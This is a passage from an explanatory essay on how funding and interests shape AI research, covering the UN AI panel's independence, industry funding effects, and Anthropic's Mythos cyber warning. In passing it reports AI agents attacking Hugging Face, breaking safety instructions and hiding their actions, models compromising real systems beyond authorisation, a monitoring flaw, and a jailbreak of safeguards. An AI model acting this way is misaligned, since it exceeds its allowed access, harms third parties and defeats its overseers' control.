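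The researchers also had to interpret what they read. Two people coded each article separately, choosing exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and none in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. This is a legitimate method, but a different team might well have produced a different total.

Birhane and colleagues say that their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs or whether these mechanisms change regulation. It also can't separate bad arguments from good ones. They list 11 kinds of argument that people use to justify capture, including the claim that existing rules are unclear or fragmented. Engine's complaint about a dozen sets of obligations would fit that category whether or not the obligations conflict.

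The paper openly urges policymakers to treat corporate influence as an emergency and suggests ways to resist it. Its count can't show how common capture is, so neither the call nor the suggestions follow from it. But Birhane and colleagues published their definitions and their rate of disagreement, and they named the foundations that support their laboratory, including the MacArthur Foundation and Luminate. All the criticisms above rely on details they chose to disclose.

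## The UN's scientific panel on AI and the effect of funding on research

Birhane and colleagues named the foundations that supported their laboratory, which let readers judge whether the money mattered. In July 2026, critics complained that a new UN scientific panel had also named its funders but hadn't shown that it was independent.

The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 to assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts every year, without recommending policies. In February 2026 it appointed 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants. The members elected as co-chairs the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its *Preliminary Report* in July.

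### What the panel disclosed

The main criticism came from Umeå University in Sweden. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) noted that the panel's report listed its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. But the panel's report didn't give the amounts or any conditions the donors set, and it included no declarations of the members' own interests.

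Tucker and colleagues wrote that this was "not evidence of capture". Their title is just as limited, since a panel can be independent without having established it. They put the burden of proof on the panel, which seems fair because the panel's authority depends on its independence and outsiders can't see the declarations.

The UN's *FAQ*, in a version written before the report came out, says members must declare every financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. The commentator Peter Kahl adds in *One Expert, Many Seats* (2026) that the UN assessed these declarations before nominating anyone and agreed on remedies where necessary, such as having a member sit out a discussion. Private checks like these can catch a serious conflict, but readers can't use them to find out whether the people who wrote a passage about a company have any connection to it.

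According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. The UN's AI panel started without settled rules. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution that didn't specify how the panel would set its procedures.

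Some members' ties to AI companies were public from the start. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) reported that the panel included Joëlle Barral, a senior director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a principal research scientist at Microsoft. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and Google has invested in Anthropic. The same announcement promised a "fully independent scientific body". Readers can take a known employer into account, but it is hard to see how a panel with two such members could be fully independent of the AI industry.

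Bengio sits on the expert advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British research fund that has awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, a nonprofit he founded. When a member of the House of Lords asked about this, the government replied that the board has no role in choosing grants. It didn't say what interests the board's members had declared or whether anyone had stepped aside. Kahl treats this as a question for the institutions and makes no allegation against Bengio. Each body may have checked its own appointment properly without anyone considering his roles together.

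### The ties that Byline Times reported

In September, the British newspaper Byline Times made a more pointed charge. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) said that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest.

Such ties don't show that any finding changed. For a donor's money to alter the report, a member would have to know or guess what the donor wanted and get 39 colleagues to accept the wording. An earlier draft with a different conclusion, or a finding contradicted by the panel's own sources, would be good evidence that this had happened.

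Four days before the article appeared, the panel had criticized OpenAI in a brief on the attack on Hugging Face by the company's agents. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports that the panel saw the neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

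We can't tell from the direction of the finding whether money influenced it, because there are plausible motives on both sides. A panel that wanted to protect investors in OpenAI would hardly have written it. But OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and some of its donors gave because they feared advanced AI, so an alarming brief might please them. Bengio has an interest in the finding too, because LawZero is trying to develop safer alternatives to the agents the brief criticises, though he presumably founded LawZero because he already believed the criticism.

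The brief itself is more informative. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, and it doesn't treat uncertainty about one as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable, so it avoids shifting the burden of proof in either direction. The press release's claim that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling" is less careful. The panel compared the attack with wider research, but a failure at one company is weak evidence for a claim about safeguards in general.

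### Criticisms that don't depend on motive

Tucker and colleagues also made objections that readers can check against the July report. The panel warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but its claims about what AI can do rely heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. The panel may have had little choice, because much of the evidence is available only from these sources, but it could have explained how it corrected for their possible bias.

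They also thought the panel had played down its members' disagreements. The panel's mandate includes documenting where scientists disagree, yet the report presents a broad consensus and notes only that "no member endorses every point". Readers can't tell whether two members or nineteen objected to a given claim.

Finally, they asked why the most advanced models and catastrophic risk got so much more attention than the harms of existing systems. This emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. Tucker and colleagues don't doubt those members' integrity, but they want the panel to explain how it ranked its topics. People tend to study what they think is important, so a panel's priorities can result from who its members are, without any donor's influence. The same is true of critics such as Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, whose field would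 have been suited by a report with more pages on existing harms.

The critics' disclosures are fuller than the panel's. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. The critique appeared in Tech Policy Press, which disclosed that it had received grants from the Omidyar Network, one of the panel's donors.

A week later, the same outlet published a different complaint, Salvaggio's (2026) *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. Salvaggio compared the panel's definition of AI with earlier official ones and found that it made the people who design and train the systems even less visible. Salvaggio saw this as an attempt at neutrality that had become political. If a definition describes what a system does but not who built it, readers may find it harder to say who is responsible when the system causes harm. But Salvaggio also quotes a sensible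 statement in the report that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm, so the panel didn't leave out developers altogether.

The panel's independence from governments has also been questioned. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert nominated by Russia when the General Assembly appointed the members. Tucker and colleagues wondered whether governments could filter the panel's reports, as they do when they approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. The UN says the panel's findings are not subject to its review or approval, which is stronger protection than the IPCC has. The secretariat is less well protected. The Council on Foreign Relations says member states had been unwilling to place it in the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging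 Technologies, which has its own policy aims. That office coordinates it anyway, together with staff from other agencies.

### How large is the funding effect?

Readers can't tell from a single report whether money influenced it. Researchers measure the effect of funding by comparing the findings of many studies of the same question, some funded by the industry and some not.

Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero did this for passive smoking in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998). They collected 106 review articles, which summarise other people's studies, and looked for ties between their authors and tobacco companies.

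| Authors of the review | Reviews | Concluded that passive smoking is not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Had tobacco industry ties | 31 | 29 (94%) |
| Had no known ties | 75 | 10 (13%) |

Barnes and Bero then controlled for each article's quality, topic, year, and whether it was peer reviewed. A tie to the industry was the only factor that still predicted the conclusion. The people who wrote the articles had broadly the same research available, so the difference in their conclusions must come from how they selected and interpreted that research, or from which writers the industry chose.

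Few funding effects are that large. The standard figures for medicine come from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), published by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It combined 75 papers that had compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that a product worked and 1.34 times as likely to draw a favourable overall conclusion. Suppose that 60 of every 100 independent studies are favourable on each count. The sponsored figures would then be:

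- Favourable results: 60 × 1.27 ≈ 76
- Favourable conclusions: 60 × 1.34 ≈ 80

The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often, so some of the bias seems to enter when researchers write up their findings.

The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual quality checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to groups, and somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. Sloppy or fraudulent work therefore can't explain much of the gap. Part of it may be innocent, because a company paying for a trial will prefer to test products that already look promising. The rest probably comes from choices that a quality checklist doesn't cover.

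### How money influences research without fraud

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes several of these choices, mostly with examples from social media.

A funder can choose which questions researchers study. Coca-Cola paid for extensive research on the link between inactivity and obesity. The link is real and worth studying, but the research draws attention away from sugar. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think technology companies do something similar when they fund research on how users behave but not on how products are designed. Google, Facebook and Twitter supported studies of "nudges", such as labels that discourage people from sharing false posts.

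The design of a study matters too. In a Meta study of whether Facebook improves well-being, results counted as significant if their p-value was below 0.1. Later studies by Meta and outside researchers looked for possible harms to the 2020 US election and used a stricter method that corrected for the number of outcomes tested. One found that votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6 per cent among people who left the platform. The p-value was 0.015 before the correction and 0.076 after it, so the researchers didn't count the effect as significant, although it would have met the well-being study's threshold of 0.1.

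The correction is good practice, because a study that tests twenty outcomes will usually find one that looks significant by chance. The problem is using a looser rule for benefits than for harms. Different teams did the two analyses, and the difference may not have been deliberate, but a reader who saw only the headline results would think Facebook's benefits were better established than its effect on votes.

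A convenient comparison can also make a product look better than it is. A drug company can test its new pill against a placebo even though doctors want to know whether it works better than the pill they already prescribe. Reflection's trial made this kind of comparison, testing Beam against another AI model with no group that used neither.

Companies also decide what to publish. Meta has released studies finding that Facebook helps people grieve, encourages reciprocity and gets voters to the polls. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that each finding may be true. But they couldn't find any published Meta study reporting that a measure against hate speech had failed, although the company has presumably tried some that did. Leaked documents show some of what the company keeps private. Four Meta employees told Congress that the company had deleted evidence of risks to children in virtual reality,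 and Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

Outsiders can't easily fill these gaps because the companies own the data. An epidemiologist can study smokers without a tobacco company's permission, but a researcher studying how a change to a chatbot affected its users needs the developer's records. That is a bigger obstacle than researchers face in most industries.

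Money also affects who stays in the field. Suppose that 100 honest laboratories study a product. Half use methods that tend to find harm and half use methods that tend not to. Each can afford one paper a year. The manufacturer picks the second half, gives them enough to publish three papers a year, and never contacts them again:

- Papers that find harm: 50 × 1 = 50
- Papers that find none: 50 × 3 = 150

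Three-quarters of the literature is now reassuring, even though the scientists are evenly divided and none of them has changed their mind. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this industrial selection. The funded laboratories will also train more students, and their scientists will win more promotions, so the imbalance can continue after the funding ends.

Hiring and firing can have the same effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Google fired Timnit Gebru after she refused to retract a paper on problems with large language models. Google said she had resigned. In either case, colleagues who watched the dispute could conclude that publishing such research might put their jobs at risk.

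Bak-Coleman and colleagues conclude that industry manipulation of technology research is "already well underway". Their examples show that companies can manipulate research and sometimes have, but not how often. Most of the examples concern social media, where Meta accounts for a large share.

### What researchers have measured in AI

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and co-authors, 2025) counts industry-funded papers at ten leading AI conferences, using the funders named in the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers. The industry-funded share rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. These figures are minimums, since some authors don't acknowledge their funding, and the data end before the boom that followed ChatGPT.

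From 2018 to 2022, 12 per cent of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of papers with none. Industry-funded papers also cited one another slightly more than papers with other kinds of funding did, and they cited more recent work.

None of this shows that industry funding changes what papers conclude. A company can afford more computing power, which may produce results that other researchers need to cite. It may also prefer to fund researchers who are already famous. Papers that cite each other may simply be about the same subject, and the difference Gnewuch and Ruas found was only about 2 per cent. Detecting a funding effect would require Barnes and Bero's method of comparing how papers with and without industry funding answer one disputed question, such as whether a certain safeguard works. Citation counts can measure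 whose work gets attention, which matters for the choice of questions, but not whether the answers are biased.

Acknowledgements also leave out earlier jobs and grants. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), Bak-Coleman and the same co-authors looked for such ties in papers from leading journals. About half of the papers had disclosable ties to industry, most of which were not disclosed. Papers with ties were also less likely to focus on the effects of the platforms' features. This is closer to evidence of influence, but it concerns the choice of topic, and researchers who find platform design uninteresting may also be more likely to take jobs at platforms.

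OpenAI's 2026 grants for research on teenagers raise the same issues. OpenAI has an interest in what such studies find. Even if it never asked to see a draft, it could fund ten excellent projects on teaching teenagers to use chatbots wisely and none on whether a chatbot feature keeps them talking too long. Outsiders could judge the programme better if they knew which proposals OpenAI had turned down, and whether the researchers it chose could use its data and could publish without its permission.

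### Philanthropic money

Some philanthropic funders also have a view. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) supported groups behind the 2023 bioweapons studies. It also funds Redwood Research, one of two organisations that OpenAI brought in to investigate after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to The Next Web's headline, Redwood is funded by a $36 million grant.

Industrial selection works just as well when the funder is a charity. If a foundation mostly funds people who share its fear of AI, a researcher who doubts the danger may be just as honest but have more trouble earning a living.

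Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Stan argues that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is coming to depend on what AI companies are worth.

That worry is reasonable, but Berger was projecting donations to all causes, and only part of the money would go to AI safety. The Next Web's short description of the article instead refers to Coefficient's "next $40bn a year". A reader who saw only that line would attribute to one foundation a sum that Berger compared to four or five times the Gates Foundation's yearly spending.

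Donors who made their fortunes at Anthropic also have conflicting interests. They may want strict safety research because they fear AI, but a damning report could lower the value of the shares they plan to give away. Redwood hasn't seemed timid so far, since it joined METR in disclosing the flaw in OpenAI's monitoring. A better test would be a case where a safety group had to criticise a company whose shares made up most of its donor's wealth.

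Foundations have also funded people working in government. In 2023, Politico reported on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies and paid their salaries. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* repeats Politico's finding that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to Anthropic, had "effectively created" the institute. Supporters of faster AI development promoted such stories because they thought people worried about AI were steering the government without its noticing.

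The practice wasn't limited to one side. A year earlier, Politico had described a similar arrangement at the White House science office. Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid some of the office's staff while Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies (Winters, 2022, *Playing Both Sides*).

A fellow's salary doesn't determine their advice, and a congressional office that can't afford a technical expert may be better off with a subsidised one than with none. But an office that gets free help from one network will hear more from that network. Everyone involved in both arrangements could have been sincere.

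### Who gets called independent

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term "boundary work" in 1983 for the ways scientists describe science to set it apart from other activities, often to win authority or money. One of his examples was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who stressed that science was practical and based on experiment when he was competing with the church for influence, but that it was theoretical and sought knowledge for its own sake when he wanted to distinguish scientists from engineers. Both descriptions were partly true, and Tyndall used whichever suited his purpose at the time.

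People who call the UN's AI panel "independent" can mean that it is independent of diplomats or of lobbyists. The UN distinguishes the panel from diplomats when it calls it "a dedicated scientific body, not a policy forum". Tucker and colleagues distinguish it from lobbyists when they say that without independence it would be hard to tell the panel from the interest groups that surround it. A panel could easily be independent of one group but not the other.

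Many people treat academics as independent by default. When US Representative Ro Khanna planned a discussion of AI on Capitol Hill, he said scholars would "bring some objectivity" that technology executives couldn't. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* found that more than two-thirds of the scholars had ties to large technology companies that Khanna hadn't disclosed. Being a professor was therefore poor evidence of having no connection to the industry. The figure doesn't show that the scholars were biased, because the watchdog group campaigns against those companies and "ties" can cover anything from a salary to a small grant years ago.

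Gieryn's idea allows for legitimate boundaries. A scientist on Google's payroll is in a different position from one who has never taken its money. But anyone who proposes a rule about who counts as independent is also deciding which experts to exclude, and the rule may exclude more people than they intend.

The Irish campaign group ICCL wanted a complete ban on conflicts of interest for a different panel, the one that advises on the European Union's AI Act. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) argues that such a body can stay impartial only if it avoids all conflicts. But ties to industry are common in the field. An earlier study that Gnewuch and Ruas cite found that 59 per cent of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. A ban would leave plenty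 of candidates but exclude many who know how the systems work.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested a compromise before the UN set up its panel. Nobody on the main expert committee would have direct ties to industry or government, but each working group could include up to three experts with industry ties. Barral and Tadesse could have helped with the research but not sat on the committee. The committee rule might also have excluded Bengio, who has advised the Canadian government since 2019. It didn't cover foundation funding, so a scientist whose whole salary came from Coefficient Giving would have qualified.

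## Anthropic's Mythos warning and the charge of marketing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it thought too dangerous to sell to the public. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that only selected organisations would get it, to give them time to repair their systems. Anthropic was clearly not an independent judge of its own model, and critics called the announcement an advertisement. Nolan (2026) noted in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that the company was worth around $380 billion and was reportedly preparing to list its shares that year. Investors might well like a company whose product is too powerful to release. Anthropic did have this incentive, but much of its warning also turned out to be true.

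### What Anthropic claimed

The announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), made three main factual claims:

- AI models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws.
- Mythos Preview had already found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.
- Such abilities would soon spread to other developers, and the effects on economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

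An attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it, which is like noticing that a lock is faulty and then getting the door open. The later evidence on finding flaws differs from the later evidence on exploiting them.

Anthropic gave access to the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations. It offered them up to $100 million in free use and promised a public report within 90 days. It also openly argued that the model's abilities were another reason why the US and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". A reader could accept every claim about software flaws and still reject that conclusion.

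Anthropic's researchers published their evidence the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They tested models on known flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. The researchers also acknowledged that the model itself had rated the severity of most of the "thousands" of flaws. Experts had reviewed only 198 reports, and agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89 per cent of them.

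Outsiders could check very little of this, because more than 99 per cent of the flaws hadn't been fixed and publishing details would have helped attackers. For some of them, Carlini and colleagues published a hash, a short code computed from a document. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the text hasn't changed since April. That prevents Anthropic from inventing a discovery later, but it doesn't show that the flaw was serious.

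Readers could look up a few flaws that developers had already fixed, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Another of the announcement's three showcase examples was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. The technical post says this flaw wasn't critical and would be hard to exploit, but the announcement leaves that out.

The best outside evidence came within days, from the British government's AI Security Institute. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The institute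 warned that its simulated network had no defenders, so it couldn't say whether the model could break into a well-defended one.

### The critics' case

*The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, argued that the 244-page system card gave readers too little to check, with no count or list of newly discovered flaws and no rate of false alarms. The critics' most developed argument, *Against credulous AI hype* on the Effective Altruism Forum, says people should read the documents released with a new model as advertising for customers and investors. On that reading, Anthropic might have been building excitement about a model that wasn't ready to release, and would have given up nothing by withholding it.

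The essay also criticises a statistic that the podcaster Rob Wiblin had repeated, that Mythos turned Firefox flaws into working attacks 72 per cent of the time. The test left out some of the browser's defences, and nearly all the successes used the same two flaws, which Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had since fixed. When Anthropic reran the test without those two, the success rate fell to 4.4 per cent, but Wiblin repeated only the higher figure. Together, the results show that the model could reliably exploit a good opening but rarely succeeded without one.

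Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, wrote the day after the announcement that "we were played". He argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that the model was only incrementally better than its predecessors and that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work, at least in simplified form.

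The timing of the next release strengthened the suspicion. On 9 June, just over a week after confidentially filing to go public, Anthropic began selling Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that block hacking (Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026). In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the April warning, and that the model had then suddenly stopped being too dangerous.

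This is partly unfair, because Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release such models once it had safeguards. But in a progress report on 22 May, *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse. It released Fable 5 eighteen days later. Anthropic may have made fast progress or lowered its standard, and outsiders couldn't tell which. The jailbreak that led the Trump administration to restrict Fable 5 in June suggests that the safeguards were still too weak. Weak safeguards count against the June release more than the April warning, because they matter most when a model is dangerous.

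One forum user replied that companies rarely market a business product by calling it extremely dangerous, or by admitting training mistakes that outsiders would struggle to discover. The point about admitting mistakes is stronger, because a bank that wants to find the holes in its own network may be very interested in a dangerous hacking tool.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI faced the same charge in February 2019, when it announced its language model GPT-2 but released only a small version. It said it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations, but many researchers accused it of chasing headlines. OpenAI had a motive too, since by the end of July it had created a profit-making arm and secured a $1 billion investment from Microsoft.

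OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November. By then, two graduate students had published a copy of about the same size, and OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The fear about GPT-2 was therefore exaggerated, or at least nobody found the harm. The fear about later models was sounder, since Acutus, the AI-written news site with the made-up reporter, is roughly what OpenAI had in mind.

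Someone who dismissed the 2019 warning as marketing would have been right about that model but wrong about where the technology was heading. The episode gives some reason to doubt a similar warning in 2026, but different evidence was available in the two cases. Firefox's developers can check whether a reported flaw is real, whereas nobody in 2019 could say how much fake news was too much.

### What held up

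The claim about exploiting flaws held up best. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured this skill. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Marcus's "incrementally better" is hard to reconcile with these results. Epoch AI explains that some people who saw little difference between the two models had used results from an early version of Mythos, or tests too easy to show a difference.

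Real break-ins followed in the summer. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*), Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic found three models had compromised systems belonging to three organisations, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. On 4 August, the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 without its hacking safeguards, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that its models were deliberately running without cyber safeguards in all these incidents.

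These incidents support the warning in a way that simulations couldn't, because they involved real organisations. They don't show that Mythos was a special case, since one of the three models in Anthropic's review, Opus 4.7, was already on general sale. A cynic could call the disclosures marketing as well, because a break-in demonstrates a model's power, but they also invite lawsuits and investigations, and a victim like Hugging Face could have contradicted a false account.

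Anthropic's forecast that such abilities would spread came true quickly. By September, OpenAI had a model at its own Critical level for cyberattacks. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

Anthropic had warned in April that attacks could become more frequent and more destructive. The British report supports the warning about frequency. It describes the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and says that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Many of the attackers used cheap open models, so the rise in attacks is evidence about AI hacking in general but weak evidence about Mythos.

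### What Anthropic overstated

By 22 May, independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked a good number of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found in open-source software:

| Flaws in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |

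About 91 per cent of the checked flaws were real, which is impressive, but only 62 per cent deserved their rating. If the rest are similar, the true number of serious flaws is about 3,900:

6,202 × 0.624 ≈ 3,870

The claim of "thousands" is therefore probably still correct, although the model's own count was much too high. The estimate assumes that the unchecked flaws resemble the checked ones, but they may be less serious, because Carlini and colleagues had said that they sent the most severe findings to reviewers first.

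In September, Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reported that nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed 21,119 of the 23,019 flaws of all severities. That is less alarming than it sounds, because the other 1,900 would be a good sample if Anthropic had drawn them at random.

Anthropic's claim of a leap in finding flaws is also doubtful, although the Firefox results at first seem to support it strongly. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that the model found 271 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in one release, 180 of them rated high severity. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in total in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

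Mozilla credits both the AI models and its own improved system for directing them. To separate their effects, someone would have to run an older model in the new system with the same budget. Mozilla also warns that a high rating doesn't mean a bug is enough by itself to attack users, and it said it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found (The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*).

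The least flattering result for Mythos came from curl, a data-transfer tool with more than twenty billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the model had listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but his team accepted only one, which was of low severity. He concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing", since other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl.

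Stenberg acknowledges that those earlier tools had already found the easy bugs, which makes curl an unusually hard test. In the same post, he writes that all modern AI models are good at finding security flaws, and that anyone with some time can now find them. That weakens the claim that Mythos was special, but it makes the wider warning more alarming, because Anthropic can't withhold other companies' models.

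In November, Anthropic's automated scanning service sent curl another 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Anthropic doesn't appear to say which model the service uses, so this is weak evidence about Mythos, but it is the second time Anthropic's tools have found real faults and overstated their severity.

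### What nobody tested

Nobody knows what would have happened if Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on general sale in April. GPT-5.5 came out without causing a catastrophe, but it was weaker than Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Marcus's remark in June that the world hadn't ended can't show whether the restricted release was necessary, because the restriction itself may have prevented a disaster.

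It is also unclear how much the delay helped. By 22 May, developers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic thinks this count misses some patches, and many developers were still within the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw. Some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The partners may have done better with their own software, but volunteer developers had little time to use their head start before the June release.

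Carlini and colleagues also claimed that non-experts could use the model for sophisticated attacks. Their evidence was that Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked it for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning. But engineers at an AI company are not typical non-experts. A fair test would compare ordinary people with and without the model, as Active Site did for laboratory biology.

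### Judging a warning that also sells

A warning can be true even if the company issuing it benefits. Anthropic stood to gain the same publicity whether Mythos Preview was dangerous or ordinary. Its motive is therefore a reason to give the announcement itself little weight and to look for evidence that would not exist if the model were ordinary.

The AI Security Institute's tests were evidence of this kind. An ordinary model would have stalled at around the same step as Opus 4.6, and the institute could have reported that. The institute depends on companies for early access, which might make it reluctant to embarrass them, but it published Mythos's failures as well as its successes.

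Specific claims also helped. OpenBSD's developers could have denied that they had a 27-year-old flaw, whereas a claim like "could reshape cybersecurity" can hardly turn out false. Anthropic also gave the model to dozens of organisations full of people who could expose an exaggeration, which would be a strange way to promote a weak model. Stenberg did expose an exaggeration, and later published the full report. Readers in April could see that the partners had access to the model, though not what they would find.

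The cost to Anthropic was the least convincing sign of sincerity. The $100 million was in credits for its own product, which cost less to supply than their list price and gave large companies a free trial. Anthropic also donated $4 million in cash to open-source security groups, which was about 70 minutes of revenue at the annual rate of $30 billion that Wiblin cited. Holding back the model might have cost far more, but only if it was ready to sell, and outsiders couldn't know whether it was. Anthropic could have made a more costly commitment by naming, in April, a test that its safeguards would have to pass before any general release, and letting someone else run it.

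## How far a reader should discount an interested source

The AI Security Institute's tests were better evidence about Mythos Preview than Anthropic's announcement. Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false.

A ratio of 1 means the evidence supports neither side. The 2023 classroom exercise on bioweapons had no control group, so its ratio was close to 1 on whether chatbots help more than search engines. A reader multiplies the ratio by their starting odds. Someone who thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false starts with odds of 1 to 1, and evidence with a ratio of 4 raises those odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent.

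An interested source may choose its evidence to suit its conclusion, and this choice changes the ratio even when every published fact is true.

### Three passes out of ten

Suppose a developer runs ten safety tests on a new system. A safe system passes each test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.5. The developer publishes three results, all passes.

If the developer picked the three tests at random, the calculation is simple:

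- Chance of three passes if the system is safe: 0.9³ = 0.729
- Chance of three passes if it is unsafe: 0.5³ = 0.125
- Likelihood ratio: 0.729 ÷ 0.125 ≈ 5.8

Now suppose the developer looked at all ten results first and would have published any three passes it could find. A safe system almost always provides three. An unsafe system also provides them unless it passes two tests or fewer, which happens only about 5.5 per cent of the time:

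- Chance of finding three passes if the system is safe: almost 1
- Chance of finding them if it is unsafe: 0.945
- Likelihood ratio: 1 ÷ 0.945 ≈ 1.06

A reader who began at even odds should be about 85 per cent confident that the system is safe in the first case and 51 per cent confident in the second. The three published results are the same in both cases, so the reader can't tell the cases apart by studying the results more closely. The reader needs to know how the developer chose the results and how many it had to choose from.

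| Tests the developer ran | Chance of at least three passes if safe | Chance if unsafe | Likelihood ratio for three hand-picked passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.125 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 0.948 | 0.313 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.500 | 2.0 |
| 10 | almost 1 | 0.945 | 1.06 |

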